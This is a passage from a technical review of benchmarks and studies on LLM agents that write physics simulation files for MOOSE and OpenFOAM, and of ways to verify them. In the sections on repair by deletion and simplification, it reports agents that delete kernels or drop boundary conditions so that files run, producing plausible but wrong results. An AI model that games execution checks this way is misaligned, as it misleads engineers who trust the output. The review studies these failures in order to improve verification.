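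The weights are also debatable. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a model left out the heat source inside a block. This removed all the internal heating, yet a missing source has a lower weight than a wrong value. Song and colleagues describe the weights as engineering choices and repeated part of their analysis with equal weights for the structural checkpoints. Feedback on the equations still helped, although the average gain for GPT-5.4 fell from 0.046 to 0.021. The list of violations is more useful than the score to someone deciding whether to trust a particular file.

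### Five wrong versions of one diffusion problem

Song and colleagues illustrate silent failure with a substance spreading through a rectangle that has a round cavity in the middle. The intended equation is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}-\nabla\cdot(D\,\nabla c)=s,$$

where $c$ is the concentration, $D$ the diffusivity, which varies from place to place, and $s$ a source or sink. Nothing crosses the cavity wall. They then changed one part of the problem at a time:

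| Change | What the simulation models instead |
|---|---|
| The cavity wall absorbs the substance | A cavity that drains its surroundings |
| The source term is missing | A region that neither produces nor consumes the substance |
| The diffusivity is the same everywhere | A uniform material |
| The time derivative is missing | The steady state, with no record of how the system reached it |
| The initial concentration is wrong | The same process from a different starting point |

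The size of the error depends on the case. In another example, the request described a surface that loses heat slowly to the surrounding air, at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between them. The model instead fixed the surface at the air temperature, as if heat could escape without resistance. Temperatures near the surface were wrong by about 80 degrees.

### The benchmark results

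In their main comparison, Song and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash repair their own files in two ways. With execution feedback, the model received evidence of whether the file ran and a general instruction to fix any problems, but no information about the physics. With equation feedback, it received the list of mismatches between its file and a contract. Both methods used the same program to fill in missing technical settings.

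With execution feedback, 39 to 40 per cent of the 220 cases ran but scored below 0.85. Equation feedback reduced this to between 28 and 31 per cent. These are shares of all cases, including those that never ran. With execution feedback, GPT-5.4's files ran in 82 per cent of cases, so almost half of its running files scored below 0.85.

A file counted as having run if it exited normally, began solving before the first error, or produced no error within two seconds. A simulation that failed to converge a minute later could still count, so these percentages don't measure the share of completed simulations with the wrong physics.

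The paper's current abstract reports a stricter test that addresses this objection. Among first attempts by three models, 41 to 60 per cent of the files that ran violated the expert's reference. The range was 39 to 56 per cent for files that ran to completion, so waiting for the simulation to finish removed few of the wrong ones. The newer GPT-6 Sol produced violations in 68 per cent of its runnable files, and the problem persisted when the model first wrote down its intended specification.

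Because a violation could be harmless, Song and colleagues compared the computed solutions on a subset of 98 cases. Of 63 comparable outputs from files with violations, 56 differed from the reference solution by more than 1 per cent, as did 6 of the 48 outputs (one in eight) from files that satisfied every check. Most violations therefore changed the answer, but the checks missed some differences.

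Boundary condition errors were the most common in the original experiments. On first attempts, 56 to 66 per cent of cases across the three models had at least one wrong or missing boundary condition, while 25 to 40 per cent had a missing or extra term. About 1 per cent had a problem with the initial condition.

Perhaps the models simply did not know MOOSE well enough. Song and colleagues tested this by giving DeepSeek V4 Flash excerpts from the official documentation:

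| Method, with documentation | Ran, scored at least 0.85 | Ran, scored lower | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 25.5% | 16.4% | 58.2% |
| Repair with execution feedback | 35.9% | 38.2% | 25.9% |
| Repair with equation feedback | 58.6% | 28.6% | 12.7% |

Execution feedback raised the share of files that ran from 42 to 74 per cent, but about two-thirds of the increase consisted of files below the threshold. The number of misleading runs more than doubled, which a user who looked only at the share of running files would miss. Some of the increase may come from the program that filled in technical settings, which the single attempts did not have.

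Equation feedback also made more files run. Song and colleagues suggest that a file written to match a contract has fewer broken references between its parts. In one case, a decaying substance should have produced a second one. The model's first file omitted the kernel linking the two and fixed the second substance's concentration at an end that should have been closed. The file ran, but the substances evolved independently, and it scored 0.62. The violation list included both mistakes, and one revision raised the score to 0.98.

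### Repair by deletion

Execution feedback can also make a nearly correct file worse. Suppose a file for the rod's first minute includes the time-derivative kernel but does not define the steel's density, so MOOSE stops with an error. Defining the density would fix the file, but deleting the kernel also removes the error. Without the kernel, the rod has its final straight-line temperature profile from the first instant, and the simulation finishes in a single step. A repair loop that tests only for errors treats the two repairs as equally good.

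Song and colleagues found that models often repaired files by deleting parts of them. In an elasticity problem, the first file referred to an undefined stiffness and scored 0.61. During repair, the model removed the stress kernels, leaving a file that MOOSE could read but that contained no physics, and the score fell to zero. In another case, a file with a minor material mismatch scored 0.90. The model restructured it, dropping two of its three boundary conditions and changing the time scheme, and the score fell to 0.41.

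In another experiment, the prompt asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to write a simpler file that would run whenever the full problem was difficult. On 20 problems with several interacting processes, the number of accepted files rose from 4 to 16. The average score barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72, but four of the files that ran scored more than 0.1 lower than before. In one case, the request was to model carbon diffusing into a two-dimensional steel part while the temperature changed, and the new file modelled only heat, in one dimension. Equation feedback got 17 files accepted, with an average score of 0.83, so making files run did not require simplifying the physics. Because the prompt invited simplification, the experiment does not measure how often agents would simplify a problem unprompted.

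### Correct terms with the wrong numbers

To test the score itself, Song and colleagues made 30 pairs of MOOSE files, each an original and a copy with a deliberate mistake. The mistakes included wrong terms, boundary values and coefficients. All the simulations converged, and execution-based tests detected none of the mistakes.

The score fell when a mistake changed the structure of the equations, but it stayed close to 1 for some wrong coefficients that noticeably changed the solution. A kernel often refers to a material property by name, while the number is elsewhere in the file, so every term can be correct and the material wrong, as with the low-conductivity rod. Of 766 imperfect first attempts, 12.5 per cent had only coefficient or material errors, and their average score was 0.94.

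Song and colleagues therefore added a second score, the share of the reference's material values and coefficients that the input file matches. Among 176 files with comparable values, 32 scored well on structure but badly on this measure. For 22 files with this problem, they gave a model the list of mismatched values. After one round of repair, the average score on this measure rose from 0.32 to 0.99. Wrong values seem easy to correct when there is a reference for them.

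Writing a contract first may make this problem worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked from its own contract and then revised the file, its average score for terms rose from 0.75 to 0.91, but its score for coefficients fell from 0.74 to 0.49. Coefficient scores for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell by less. Some of this may be an artefact of the scoring, since in one example the tool read a diffusivity as text instead of a number and marked it as a mismatch. Either way, the overall score can improve while the numbers that determine a heat flux get worse.

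### Who writes the contract

Outside the benchmark, a language model produces the contract from the request. A model then writes the input file from the contract and revises it up to twice if the score is below 0.85. If the contract is based on a misreading of the request, an input file with the same error can pass, as with the rod's cold plate.

According to the current abstract, feedback based on a model's own reading of the request can carry errors in that reading into the code, and can then be worse than asking the model to check its work. As the errors in the contract are corrected, the feedback becomes better than a self-check. The benefit comes from both the comparison and a correct specification, and having a user read the contract before the run is a plausible way to get a correct one.

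Agents that write their own tests can still submit wrong code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines 249 incorrect submissions from agents that had written finite-element code from detailed mathematical specifications and checked it themselves. In 73 per cent of these submissions, the tests covered too little of the task, and in 70 per cent the agent relied on generic consistency checks. In 28.5 per cent, the tests contained the same error as the code.

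Using separate agents for coding and testing appears to help. With a single agent, Claude Opus 5 had a 77 per cent chance of solving a task in all three attempts. The best result with separate agents was 89 per cent. Hamdi and colleagues describe this arrangement as exploratory, and their tasks came with full specifications, so the gain may not carry over to vague requests.

### MOOSEnger and manufactured solutions

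MOOSEnger is a simulation agent that gives a language model tools for looking up MOOSE documentation and for checking, running and repairing input files. Its developers tested it on 200 requests from eight areas, including diffusion, plasticity and reactor meshes. With GPT-5.2, 179 of the resulting files ran, compared with 10 without the tools. With Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, 153 ran with the tools and none without them.

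These are big improvements, but a file passed this test if MOOSE exited with code zero. That is nearly enough for some requests, such as one for a tiny diffusion problem that runs quickly. But another request specifies a steel rod with a conductivity of 45 W/(m K), and a file with a conductivity of 4.5 could also have passed.

In MOOSEnger, every edit creates a new version of the input file, and checks on earlier versions do not count towards accepting the new one. A repair that deletes part of the file must therefore be checked again, but the deletion will be caught only if one of the checks compares the file with the request.

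The developers ran a second, stricter test using the method of manufactured solutions. Normally, a person writes down a problem and then looks for its solution. This method starts with a solution and works out which problem it solves. For example, choose

$$u^*(x,y)=\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y)$$

on a square with sides of length 1, and suppose the intended equation is $-\nabla^2u=f$. Differentiating $u^*$ twice in each direction gives the source term

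$$f=2\pi^2\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y).$$

The chosen function is zero on all four edges, which gives the boundary conditions. A simulation with this source and these conditions should reproduce $u^*$, so a program can calculate the error at every point without anyone having solved the equation.

MOOSEnger, using Gemma 4 31B, received ten such problems with the source terms already worked out. A language model judged whether each file represented the requested physics, and all ten passed (how far to trust such judges is a separate matter). A numerical test then compared each result $u_h$ with the exact solution using

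$$E=\sqrt{\int_\Omega(u_h-u^*)^2\,d\Omega},$$

where $\Omega$ is the square, and required an error of at most 0.1. Eight files passed.

The two files that failed did not run successfully. In one, the agent had set up a constraint on the average concentration incorrectly, and the solver stopped after 50 iterations. In the other, a fluid-flow problem, the file had the names of functions where MOOSE requires numbers. The judge had passed both. Because checking the exit code would have been enough to reject both files, the experiment contains no example of the accuracy test catching a simulation that ran with the wrong physics.

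The tolerance was also too loose for some of the problems. In the phase-field case, the exact solution is 0.5 plus a small bump that shrinks over time. By the end of the simulation, a field equal to 0.5 everywhere would have an error of only 0.018. MOOSEnger's file had an error of 0.017 and passed. In the diffusion example above, a diffusivity 20 per cent too high would give an error of about 0.08 and also pass.

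Refining the mesh would expose both kinds of problem. If the file encodes the intended equation, the error should shrink towards zero, whereas a wrong diffusivity leaves an error that refinement cannot remove. An ordinary mesh study has no known solution to measure the error against. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026), which tests programs for solving partial differential equations, found that among seven programs that ran, convergence under refinement did not distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones. It notes that a manufactured solution would have caught one of the wrong programs, which a language model had written. MOOSEnger's developers used only one mesh for each problem and plan to add refinement studies.

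A manufactured solution replaces the real sources and usually the real boundary conditions, so it does not test the ones it replaces. It can show that the conduction term and the conductivity are right even if one end is wrongly insulated in the user's own file.

The source term must also come from the specification. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that generates manufactured solutions and their source terms, then runs the convergence studies. Suppose such an agent tests the rod file, which has a conductivity of 5, and chooses the solution $T^*=\sin(\pi x)$. If it derives the source from the specified conductivity of 50, it gets $50\pi^2\sin(\pi x)$, and the computed temperatures are ten times too high. If it uses the conductivity in the file, it gets $5\pi^2\sin(\pi x)$, and the error shrinks to zero as the mesh becomes finer.

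## Flow simulations that are numerically sound but miss the requested result

Most fluid-flow agents use OpenFOAM, which does not expose its equations the way MOOSE does. Researchers can instead compare an agent's finished simulation with a reference simulation of the same problem. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 tasks and scored the numerics separately from the requested result. Its agent produced 62 numerically sound simulations, and only 6 of those gave the right result.

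### Three tests and an acceptance rate

The 100 tasks in the benchmark, ExtFoamBench, fall into ten families, such as air flowing past a wing section, a bubble rising through a liquid, and a stirred reactor. Each family has a basic task and nine variants with changes such as different operating conditions, meshes, solvers or turbulence models (approximations of the effect of eddies that the simulation does not resolve). The agent gets a written request and any geometry files it needs, but not the reference simulation.

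When the agent has finished, a script applies three tests:

| Test | Condition for a pass | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Execution completion | Every required program finishes | The mesh generator and the solver both finish in the time allowed |
| Numerical soundness | The computation is stable, bounded and converged | The fraction of each cell filled with water stays between −0.001 and 1.001 |
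| Quantity-of-interest satisfaction | The requested result meets the task's criteria | The drag coefficient is within 5 per cent of the reference |

A test fails if any criterion fails or if evidence is missing, such as when the agent never records the drag. The tolerances have a minimum size, because a percentage tolerance is useless for a value near zero. For example, a symmetrical wing section pointing straight into the wind has no lift, so the script allows its lift coefficient to be off by 0.001.

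Let $E_i$, $N_i$ and $Q_i$ equal 1 if task $i$ passes the tests for execution, numerics and quantity of interest, and 0 if it fails. The task acceptance rate over $n$ tasks is

$$\text{TAR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_iN_iQ_i,$$

which counts only tasks that pass all three. Yin and colleagues call the difference between this rate and the share of tasks that finished the "executability–acceptability gap".

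The third test depends most on the request, but it would not be enough alone because an unfinished or faulty computation can produce the right number by accident. *CFD Forge* gives the example of a nozzle simulation that agrees with theory even though the flow has not settled.

### Sound simulations with wrong results

EasyFoam is a general coding agent with a library of instructions, called skills, for planning, meshing, running and checking OpenFOAM simulations. When a check fails, it returns to the earliest stage that could have caused the failure and redoes everything that depends on it. It cannot check its result against the reference, so it relies on the request and the simulation's own output.

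Yin and colleagues compared it with three earlier agents, which draw on OpenFOAM's tutorial examples and repair their files when a run fails:

| Agent | Finished | Numerically sound | Requested quantity right | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

EasyFoam failed to finish 28 tasks, and another 10 failed because of poor numerics. The largest group of failures was the 56 simulations that finished and were numerically sound but did not produce the requested result. In 51 of these, the agent extracted the required metrics, but at least one, such as the shape of a bubble or a flow rate, disagreed with the reference.

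To check whether the tolerances were too strict, Yin and colleagues rescored the same simulations with all the adjustable tolerances halved and then doubled. EasyFoam passed 6 tasks with the original tolerances, 4 with the halved ones and 9 with the doubled ones. The other agents passed none at any setting. Of the 63 finished EasyFoam simulations that still failed with doubled tolerances, 58 had at least one error larger than the new limit, so most were not near misses.

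Counting finished runs can also rank agents in the wrong order. Yin and colleagues ran the same four agents on FoamBench, a set of 126 easier OpenFOAM tasks from *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). Foam-Agent finished 75 tasks and passed all three tests on 5, while ChatCFD finished 44 and passed all three on 21. EasyFoam finished 123 and passed all three on 52.

### More sound simulations, but the same share of right ones

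Yin and colleagues then let EasyFoam improve its skills. A language model read the records of earlier tasks and proposed changes to the instructions, and the system kept a change if it raised the score on other tasks. After three rounds, they compared the old and new skills on 57 tasks that had played no part in the process:

| | Original skills | Revised skills |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 45 | 54 |
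| Numerically sound | 33 | 50 |
| Requested quantity right | 22 | 27 |
| All three | 18 | 27 |

With the revised skills, 17 more simulations were numerically sound, but only 5 more had the right quantity. Accepted tasks rose by 9 because 4 of the original simulations had the right quantity but unsound numerics, and none of the later ones did.

With the original skills, 18 of the 33 sound simulations (55 per cent) were right, compared with 27 of 50 (54 per cent) with the revised skills. The newly sound simulations may come from harder tasks, so this does not prove that the revisions had no effect on the physics. Still, users had no more reason to trust the result of a sound simulation from the improved agent than one from the original.

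The opposite also happened in a separate comparison on 63 FoamBench tasks. A plain coding agent produced 44 sound simulations and got the requested quantity right in 23. An agent that had the skills but could not repair its work produced 43 sound simulations and got the quantity right in 32. The written guidance led to nine more correct results, but a numerical check alone would have shown no improvement.

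One of the revised instructions concerns the last step, in which the agent extracts a number from the output. In a simulation of convection between a floor and a ceiling, the heat entering and the heat leaving did not seem to balance. The agent had recorded the heat flow only every 50 seconds, so it resumed the simulation and recorded it every second. Yin and colleagues later calculated the average imbalance from these new records. It was 0.6 per cent using every value and 1.6 per cent using every fiftieth value. Both figures describe the same flow, so an agent that relied on the larger one might have started changing a simulation that had little wrong with it.

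### The run that stopped at iteration 145

The FoamBench task squareBend/4 shows how a simulation can miss the request even when the agent has copied every requested value correctly. The task was to simulate steady flow through a duct with a sharp bend. The request specified the inlet mass flow (0.5 kg/s), the fluid's properties, and a run of 500 iterations with results saved every 100.

Two versions of EasyFoam, one with repair and one without, attempted the task independently. Both wrote the right values into the right files, including an end point of 500, but both solver runs stopped at iteration 145 with a normal exit code and a message that the solution had converged.

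The cause was a block of settings inherited from an OpenFOAM tutorial, which stopped the solver once the residuals fell below $10^{-4}$ for velocity and $10^{-3}$ for pressure, enthalpy and two turbulence quantities. The request did not mention such a rule, so checking the files for each requested value would not have revealed the problem. The log message was also of a kind that usually reassures engineers.

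The version without repair identified the rule but was not allowed to act on it, and it failed the task. The full version deleted the block, kept the mesh and boundary conditions unchanged, and ran the solver again. The new run reached iteration 500, saved the results on schedule and passed all three tests.

Deleting part of a file was the right repair here, whereas the MOOSE models had often deleted physics to get rid of an error. EasyFoam detected that something was missing because it compared the run with the requested end point. A repair loop that checked only for errors would have left the file unchanged.

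The solver stopped at iteration 145, so it never produced the results the user had requested at iterations 200, 300, 400 and 500. Iteration 145 might have been enough for someone who wanted only the settled flow, since a converged solution should change little afterwards. But OpenFOAM's residuals usually start near 1, so a threshold of $10^{-3}$ requires a drop of only about three orders of magnitude, and Oberkampf and Trucano recommend five or six.

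Checks on whether a run has finished can also miss one that has. In a shallow-water task, the simulation reached its 100-second end point, but EasyFoam's record-keeping tool did not detect this because the line in the log began with a space. A version of the agent that could only retry the whole task reran the entire simulation and hit the same problem. The full version removed the spaces.

### Compatible settings and requested settings

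Another approach is to prevent bad settings before the run. *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this with rules about which OpenFOAM settings belong together. For example, an inlet with a fixed total pressure needs extra thermodynamic data if the fluid is compressible, but not if it is incompressible. A language model that copies the setting from a similar-looking example can easily get this wrong.

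PhyNiKCE labels about 400 OpenFOAM tutorials by solver, turbulence model and compressibility. When the agent writes a file that defines the fluid's properties, the system first searches for examples with the same solver and turbulence model. If it finds none, it searches for the same solver with any turbulence model, then for the same turbulence model and compressibility, and so on. The last search has no physical condition, so the rules are less rigid than Fan and colleagues suggest.

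PhyNiKCE was tested on 13 setups of a wing section and a nozzle, with 100 runs for each version of the agent. All versions used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The baseline, which used ChatCFD's design, ran for at least ten steps without crashing in 42 runs and gave accurate results in 26. PhyNiKCE completed at least ten steps without crashing in 81 runs and gave accurate results in 51.

Both numbers nearly doubled, but among the simulations that ran, the accurate share was almost the same, at 62 per cent for the baseline and 63 per cent for PhyNiKCE. EasyFoam's revised skills had a similar result. A likely reason is that compatibility rules exclude settings that would not work for any request. Some of the tasks set the wing at 10 degrees to the wind and others at 15, but both angles are compatible with any solver, so only the request determines which is right.

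Fan and colleagues judge accuracy more by whether a simulation meets the request than by whether it predicts nature. At 15 degrees, one turbulence model gave pressures that differed from measurements on a real wing, a known weakness of that model. They attribute the difference to the model and say that the agent set it up correctly. A user who asked for that turbulence model would have received the requested simulation, although it would not have predicted the pressures well.

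WindPilot, a system by Qu and colleagues, takes its checks from the request itself. It compares an agent's settings and output with the task's contract while the agent can still change them. With the same language model and step limit, it raised the number of urban wind tasks that earned numerical credit from 6 to 17 out of 30. Much of the gain came from better records, which the scorer needs to recompute a result.

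One task compared air movement over a city with and without heating from the ground. The baseline agent solved all three cases but left the raw velocities of one case out of its list of evidence, so the scorer could not recompute the result. WindPilot's review, in which a language model reads the evidence after the fixed checks pass, found that the heat flow from the ground did not match the contract. The agent corrected it and ran all three cases again. The scorer could then recompute the result, but the task received only 85 of 100 points, apparently losing the 15 for agreement with the reference.

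### One reference for each task

An agent whose result disagrees with the reference is not always wrong. Each ExtFoamBench task has a single reference, a simulation that Yin and colleagues set up and ran, not a measurement. If the request allows several valid choices, an agent can fail by making a valid choice that differs from the one in the reference.

Yin and colleagues tested their references by rerunning the reference simulation for the first task in each family, once unchanged, once with stricter solver settings and once with a deliberate physical mistake. The script accepted every unchanged run and every run with stricter settings, and it rejected all ten runs with a mistake. However, the mistakes were large, such as reversed gravity or a viscosity ten times too high. The test covered only 10 of the 100 tasks, and none of the simulations used a different but equally valid setup.

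Some criteria could reject such a setup. One family of tasks measures $y^+$, the distance from a wall to the centre of the nearest mesh cell in units that depend on the flow:

$$y^+=\frac{u_\tau\,y}{\nu}.$$

Here $y$ is the distance, $\nu$ is the viscosity divided by the density, and $u_\tau$ is a velocity calculated from the friction at the wall. The tolerance in one such task is 10 per cent. If an agent made the cells at the wall half as thick, $y^+$ would fall by about half and the agent would fail the task, even if the finer mesh gave a more accurate value for the friction. That is fair only if the request specified the mesh.

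Yin and colleagues say that their prompts give enough detail to complete the tasks without further questions. The errors that exceeded even the doubled tolerances also suggest that most of the 56 failures were real, since sensible choices of mesh should not change a drag coefficient by more than 10 per cent. But nobody has checked each failure for valid alternatives, so 56 is better read as an upper limit on the number of real failures.

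The comparison between agents is weaker evidence. Yin and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the agent that did best on it, and they had to adapt the other three to a newer version of OpenFOAM. All four used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. ChatCFD had half an hour per task while the others had two hours, but it reached its limit on only 5 of 226 tasks.

### FoamBench scores and stronger models

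FoamBench results for other models use several definitions of success. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as a success if the simulation ran, and reports that Foam-Agent succeeded on 88.2 per cent of 110 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The developers of FoamBench, several of whom also worked on Foam-Agent, set a stricter standard. Somasekharan and colleagues compare the final flow field with a reference by calculating

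$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}\times100\%,$$

where $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the reference and computed values at each point. A successful simulation has to run and have an NMSE of at most 10 per cent. With the same language model, Foam-Agent had an execution score of 0.836 on the 110 basic tasks, meaning that about 84 per cent ran, but a success rate of only 34 per cent. Its files looked good, with scores of 0.88 for the folder structure and 0.78 for the similarity of the text to the reference files. On 16 advanced tasks, 62.5 per cent ran and 25 per cent succeeded. In one of these, the request gave the positions and sizes of two square obstacles, and Foam-Agent built the wrong geometry.

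The 10 per cent limit is looser than it sounds because the formula squares the errors. If the computed velocity is 30 per cent too high everywhere, the NMSE is $0.3^2=9$ per cent and the simulation passes. The 34 per cent may therefore include results that an engineer would reject.

Newer models do far better on the basic tasks. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) gave the 110 tasks to general coding agents not specially designed for simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 106, GPT-5.5 on 102 and DeepSeek V4 on 98. Shi and Zhang say they counted a task as a success only if the flow fields were close enough to the reference. They understate the progress by comparing these scores with Foam-Agent's 88.2 per cent, which measures execution, when the fairer comparison is with 34 per cent.

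These tasks are variations on 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, and the best score came from a setup that required the agent to read the relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 89 tasks. Each score comes from a single run. The tutorials can also mislead agents, as they did in the squareBend case. Shi and Zhang report that one of the main kinds of failure is when agents copy every setting from a tutorial and overlook special instructions in the request.

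Strong models seem very reliable when the request leaves them few decisions. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), the prompts for 50 physics programs specified the numerical method, the boundary conditions and the convergence test, and the agents based on Opus and GPT models got all 50 right. ExtFoamBench requires more judgement about the setup, and Yin and colleagues did not test any model stronger than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on it. Stronger models would probably pass more than 6 tasks, but how many more is unknown.

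Stronger models still make mistakes, but their programs rarely crash. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) reports 3,072 attempts by OpenAI's Codex agent, with GPT-5.5, to write programs that solve partial differential equations. Of these, 2,101 passed. The agent passed 93 per cent of attempts at tasks without coupling between equations, but only 44 per cent at tasks with it. Because 871 attempts failed on accuracy and only 4 failed while running, a repair loop that waited for an error message would rarely have been triggered. Some of the inaccurate results may come from a poor numerical method rather than a misunderstood problem.

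## A reactor model whose errors looked like correct physics

Benchmarks measure how many simulations are wrong, but they provide little information about how a wrong simulation can pass repeated checks by someone trying to get it right. *False Summit and Silent Drift*, by Chi-Chun Chiang and Shih-Ming He, follows one project through 71 prompts. The lead researcher built a model of a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with help from AI assistants. The researcher had studied electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE.

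Chiang and He name two kinds of semantic misalignment. A false summit is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics. In silent drift, a wrong number or geometric assumption passes unnoticed from one stage of the work to the next.

### The reactor and the six stages

The reactor is a horizontal tube, 60 cm long and 2.54 cm across, with a small piece of copper foil inside. The pressure is 106.6 Pa, about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane enter at 300 K, and a furnace heats the middle 40 cm of the tube to 1273 K. Methane breaks down on the hot copper and leaves carbon that forms graphene. Hydrogen removes some of this carbon, a process called etching.

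The researcher tried three ways of prompting. The simplest was a single prompt that asked for the complete model. Another was to build the model in six stages, giving the assistant only the geometry and operating conditions. The last used the same six stages and added four instructions from published research:

- Hydrogen takes part in both activation and etching.
- The methane transport equation must include the gas density.
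- An equation must keep the surface coverage within bounds.
- Partial pressure governs how densely graphene begins to form.

The assistants were GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. One of the GPT runs switched to GPT-5.5 during its last stage.

The single prompt never produced a simulation that converged. This was frustrating but fairly safe, because nobody could mistake the result for an answer. Working in stages produced models that ran, but it also introduced silent failures.

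Before each stage, the researcher fixed a criterion that the model had to meet:

| Stage | What it adds | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends and 1273 K in the furnace |
| 2 | Methane transport | Uniform methane when there is no reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | Velocity on the centreline twice the inlet velocity, within 1 per cent |
| 4 | Effect of heat on flow | Gas speeds up as its density falls |
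| 5 | Methane transport in expanding gas | Mass conserved within 1 per cent, and uniform methane when there is no reaction |
| 6 | Surface reaction | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane balanced within 0.3 per cent, and Stage 5 recovered when the reaction is off |

### Methane that disappeared without a reaction

In the steady state, the methane in the gas should satisfy

$$\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\mathbf{u}\,Y)=\nabla\cdot(\rho D\,\nabla Y),$$

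where $\rho$ is the gas density, $\mathbf{u}$ the velocity, $Y$ the share of the gas's mass that is methane, and $D$ the diffusivity. The left-hand side is advection, the transport of methane by the moving gas. Conservation of the gas as a whole requires $\nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{u})=0$. A constant $Y$ makes both sides zero, so if no reaction uses up methane, $Y$ should equal its inlet value everywhere.

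Without the literature instructions, both assistants left the density out of the advection term and used $\nabla\cdot(\mathbf{u}Y)$. The product rule splits this into two parts:

$$\nabla\cdot(\mathbf{u}\,Y)=\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla Y+Y\,\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}.$$

The last part is zero for a fluid that does not expand, such as water at a steady temperature. In the reactor, the gas's density falls by a factor of $1273/300\approx4.2$ as it warms up, so it has to move about 4.2 times faster to carry the same mass. $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}$ measures this expansion and reaches roughly 100 per second. Where the gas heats up, this part of the equation therefore removes methane in proportion to the amount present, much as a chemical reaction would.

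In a simplified one-dimensional tube without diffusion, the wrong equation keeps $uY$ constant, so $Y$ falls to about 24 per cent of its inlet value in the furnace and recovers as the gas cools. The dip was much smaller in the actual simulation, from 0.002500 to 0.002483, but it was centred on the copper, where somebody would expect a reaction to use up methane. In the corrected models, $Y$ varied by only about 0.0000002, so the false dip was roughly 80 times too deep, but the researcher had no corrected model to compare it with at the time.

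The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a false loss of 73 per cent of the methane, but this came from a different run in which the advection term had almost no effect. Diffusion alone cannot use up methane, so something else must have removed it in that run. Chiang and He do not identify what, so the smaller dip is better evidence for their explanation.

MOOSE's source code also supports it. The advection kernel that the assistants chose, defined in *INSFVScalarFieldAdvection.C*, calculates the flow through each face of a mesh cell as velocity times the variable, with no density. The kernel is documented as advecting "an arbitrary quantity", and it would work correctly if that quantity were $\rho Y$ instead of $Y$. The mistake was to use it for a mass fraction in a gas that expands fourfold.

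Switching off the surface reaction exposes the problem without any knowledge of graphene chemistry, because any remaining dip must be false. Chiang and He recommend rejecting the model if $Y$ varies by more than 0.01 per cent, whatever explanation the assistant offers. The check has to include the middle of the tube. In the one-dimensional example, the gas cools back to 300 K by the outlet and the methane returns to its inlet value, so comparing only the two ends would not reveal the dip. Running the test at Stage 2 would not have helped either, because the model did not yet include thermal expansion of the gas.

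The 0.01 per cent limit may still be too loose. The real dip in the corrected models is about 0.008 per cent, so a model could pass with an error as large as the effect of the reaction.

Fixing the equation took several attempts. The assistants first tried to give the kernel a density, but it has no such setting. One workaround produced a 4.4 per cent error in mass conservation. Switching to a different set of kernels, which transport $\rho Y$, solved the problem and reduced the difference between inlet and outlet to below 0.01 per cent.

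### A surface that filled in half a second

The second false summit concerned the copper surface. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of it that graphene covers. The model should calculate how this changes from

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\frac{J_{\text{dep}}-J_{\text{etch}}}{\Gamma},$$

$$J_{\text{dep}}=k_{\text{dep}}\,p_{\text{CH}_4}^{\,n}(1-\theta)^{\alpha},\qquad J_{\text{etch}}=k_{\text{etch}}\,p_{\text{H}_2}^{\,\beta}\,\theta.$$

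$J_{\text{dep}}$ and $J_{\text{etch}}$ are the rates per square metre at which carbon arrives and leaves, and $\Gamma$ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. The $k$ values depend on temperature, the $p$ values are the partial pressures of methane and hydrogen, and $n$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants.

The factor containing $1-\theta$ represents the bare copper, so deposition slows as the surface fills, which makes the growth self-limiting. In Claude's final model, deposition on bare copper was 19 times as fast as etching on a fully covered surface. With $\alpha=1$, the two processes balance when $19(1-\theta)=\theta$, which gives a coverage of 0.95.

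Claude wrote three wrong versions of this reaction model, even though it had the literature instructions. The first left out etching and the self-limiting factor. In the second, the reaction had no effect on the gas, the coverage calculation used a fixed methane value instead of the local one, and the units were inconsistent. The third was the one that passed the conservation and bounds checks, but it had an error in the density formula, and coverage reached 0.985 within half a second.

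Half a second is too short. A bare surface takes roughly $\Gamma/J_{\text{dep}}$ to fill. A complete layer contains $6.3\times10^{-5}$ moles of carbon per square metre, and Claude's corrected model deposits $1.1\times10^{-8}$ kg of methane per square metre per second, or about $6.9\times10^{-7}$ moles. The surface should therefore take around 90 seconds to fill, almost 200 times longer than in the simulation. Other figures in the paper give an even longer time. For example, the combined rate of deposition and etching, $5.74\times10^{-4}$ per second, corresponds to about 1,700 seconds.

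The density error was easy to make. The density of an ideal gas is

$$\rho=\frac{pM}{RT},$$

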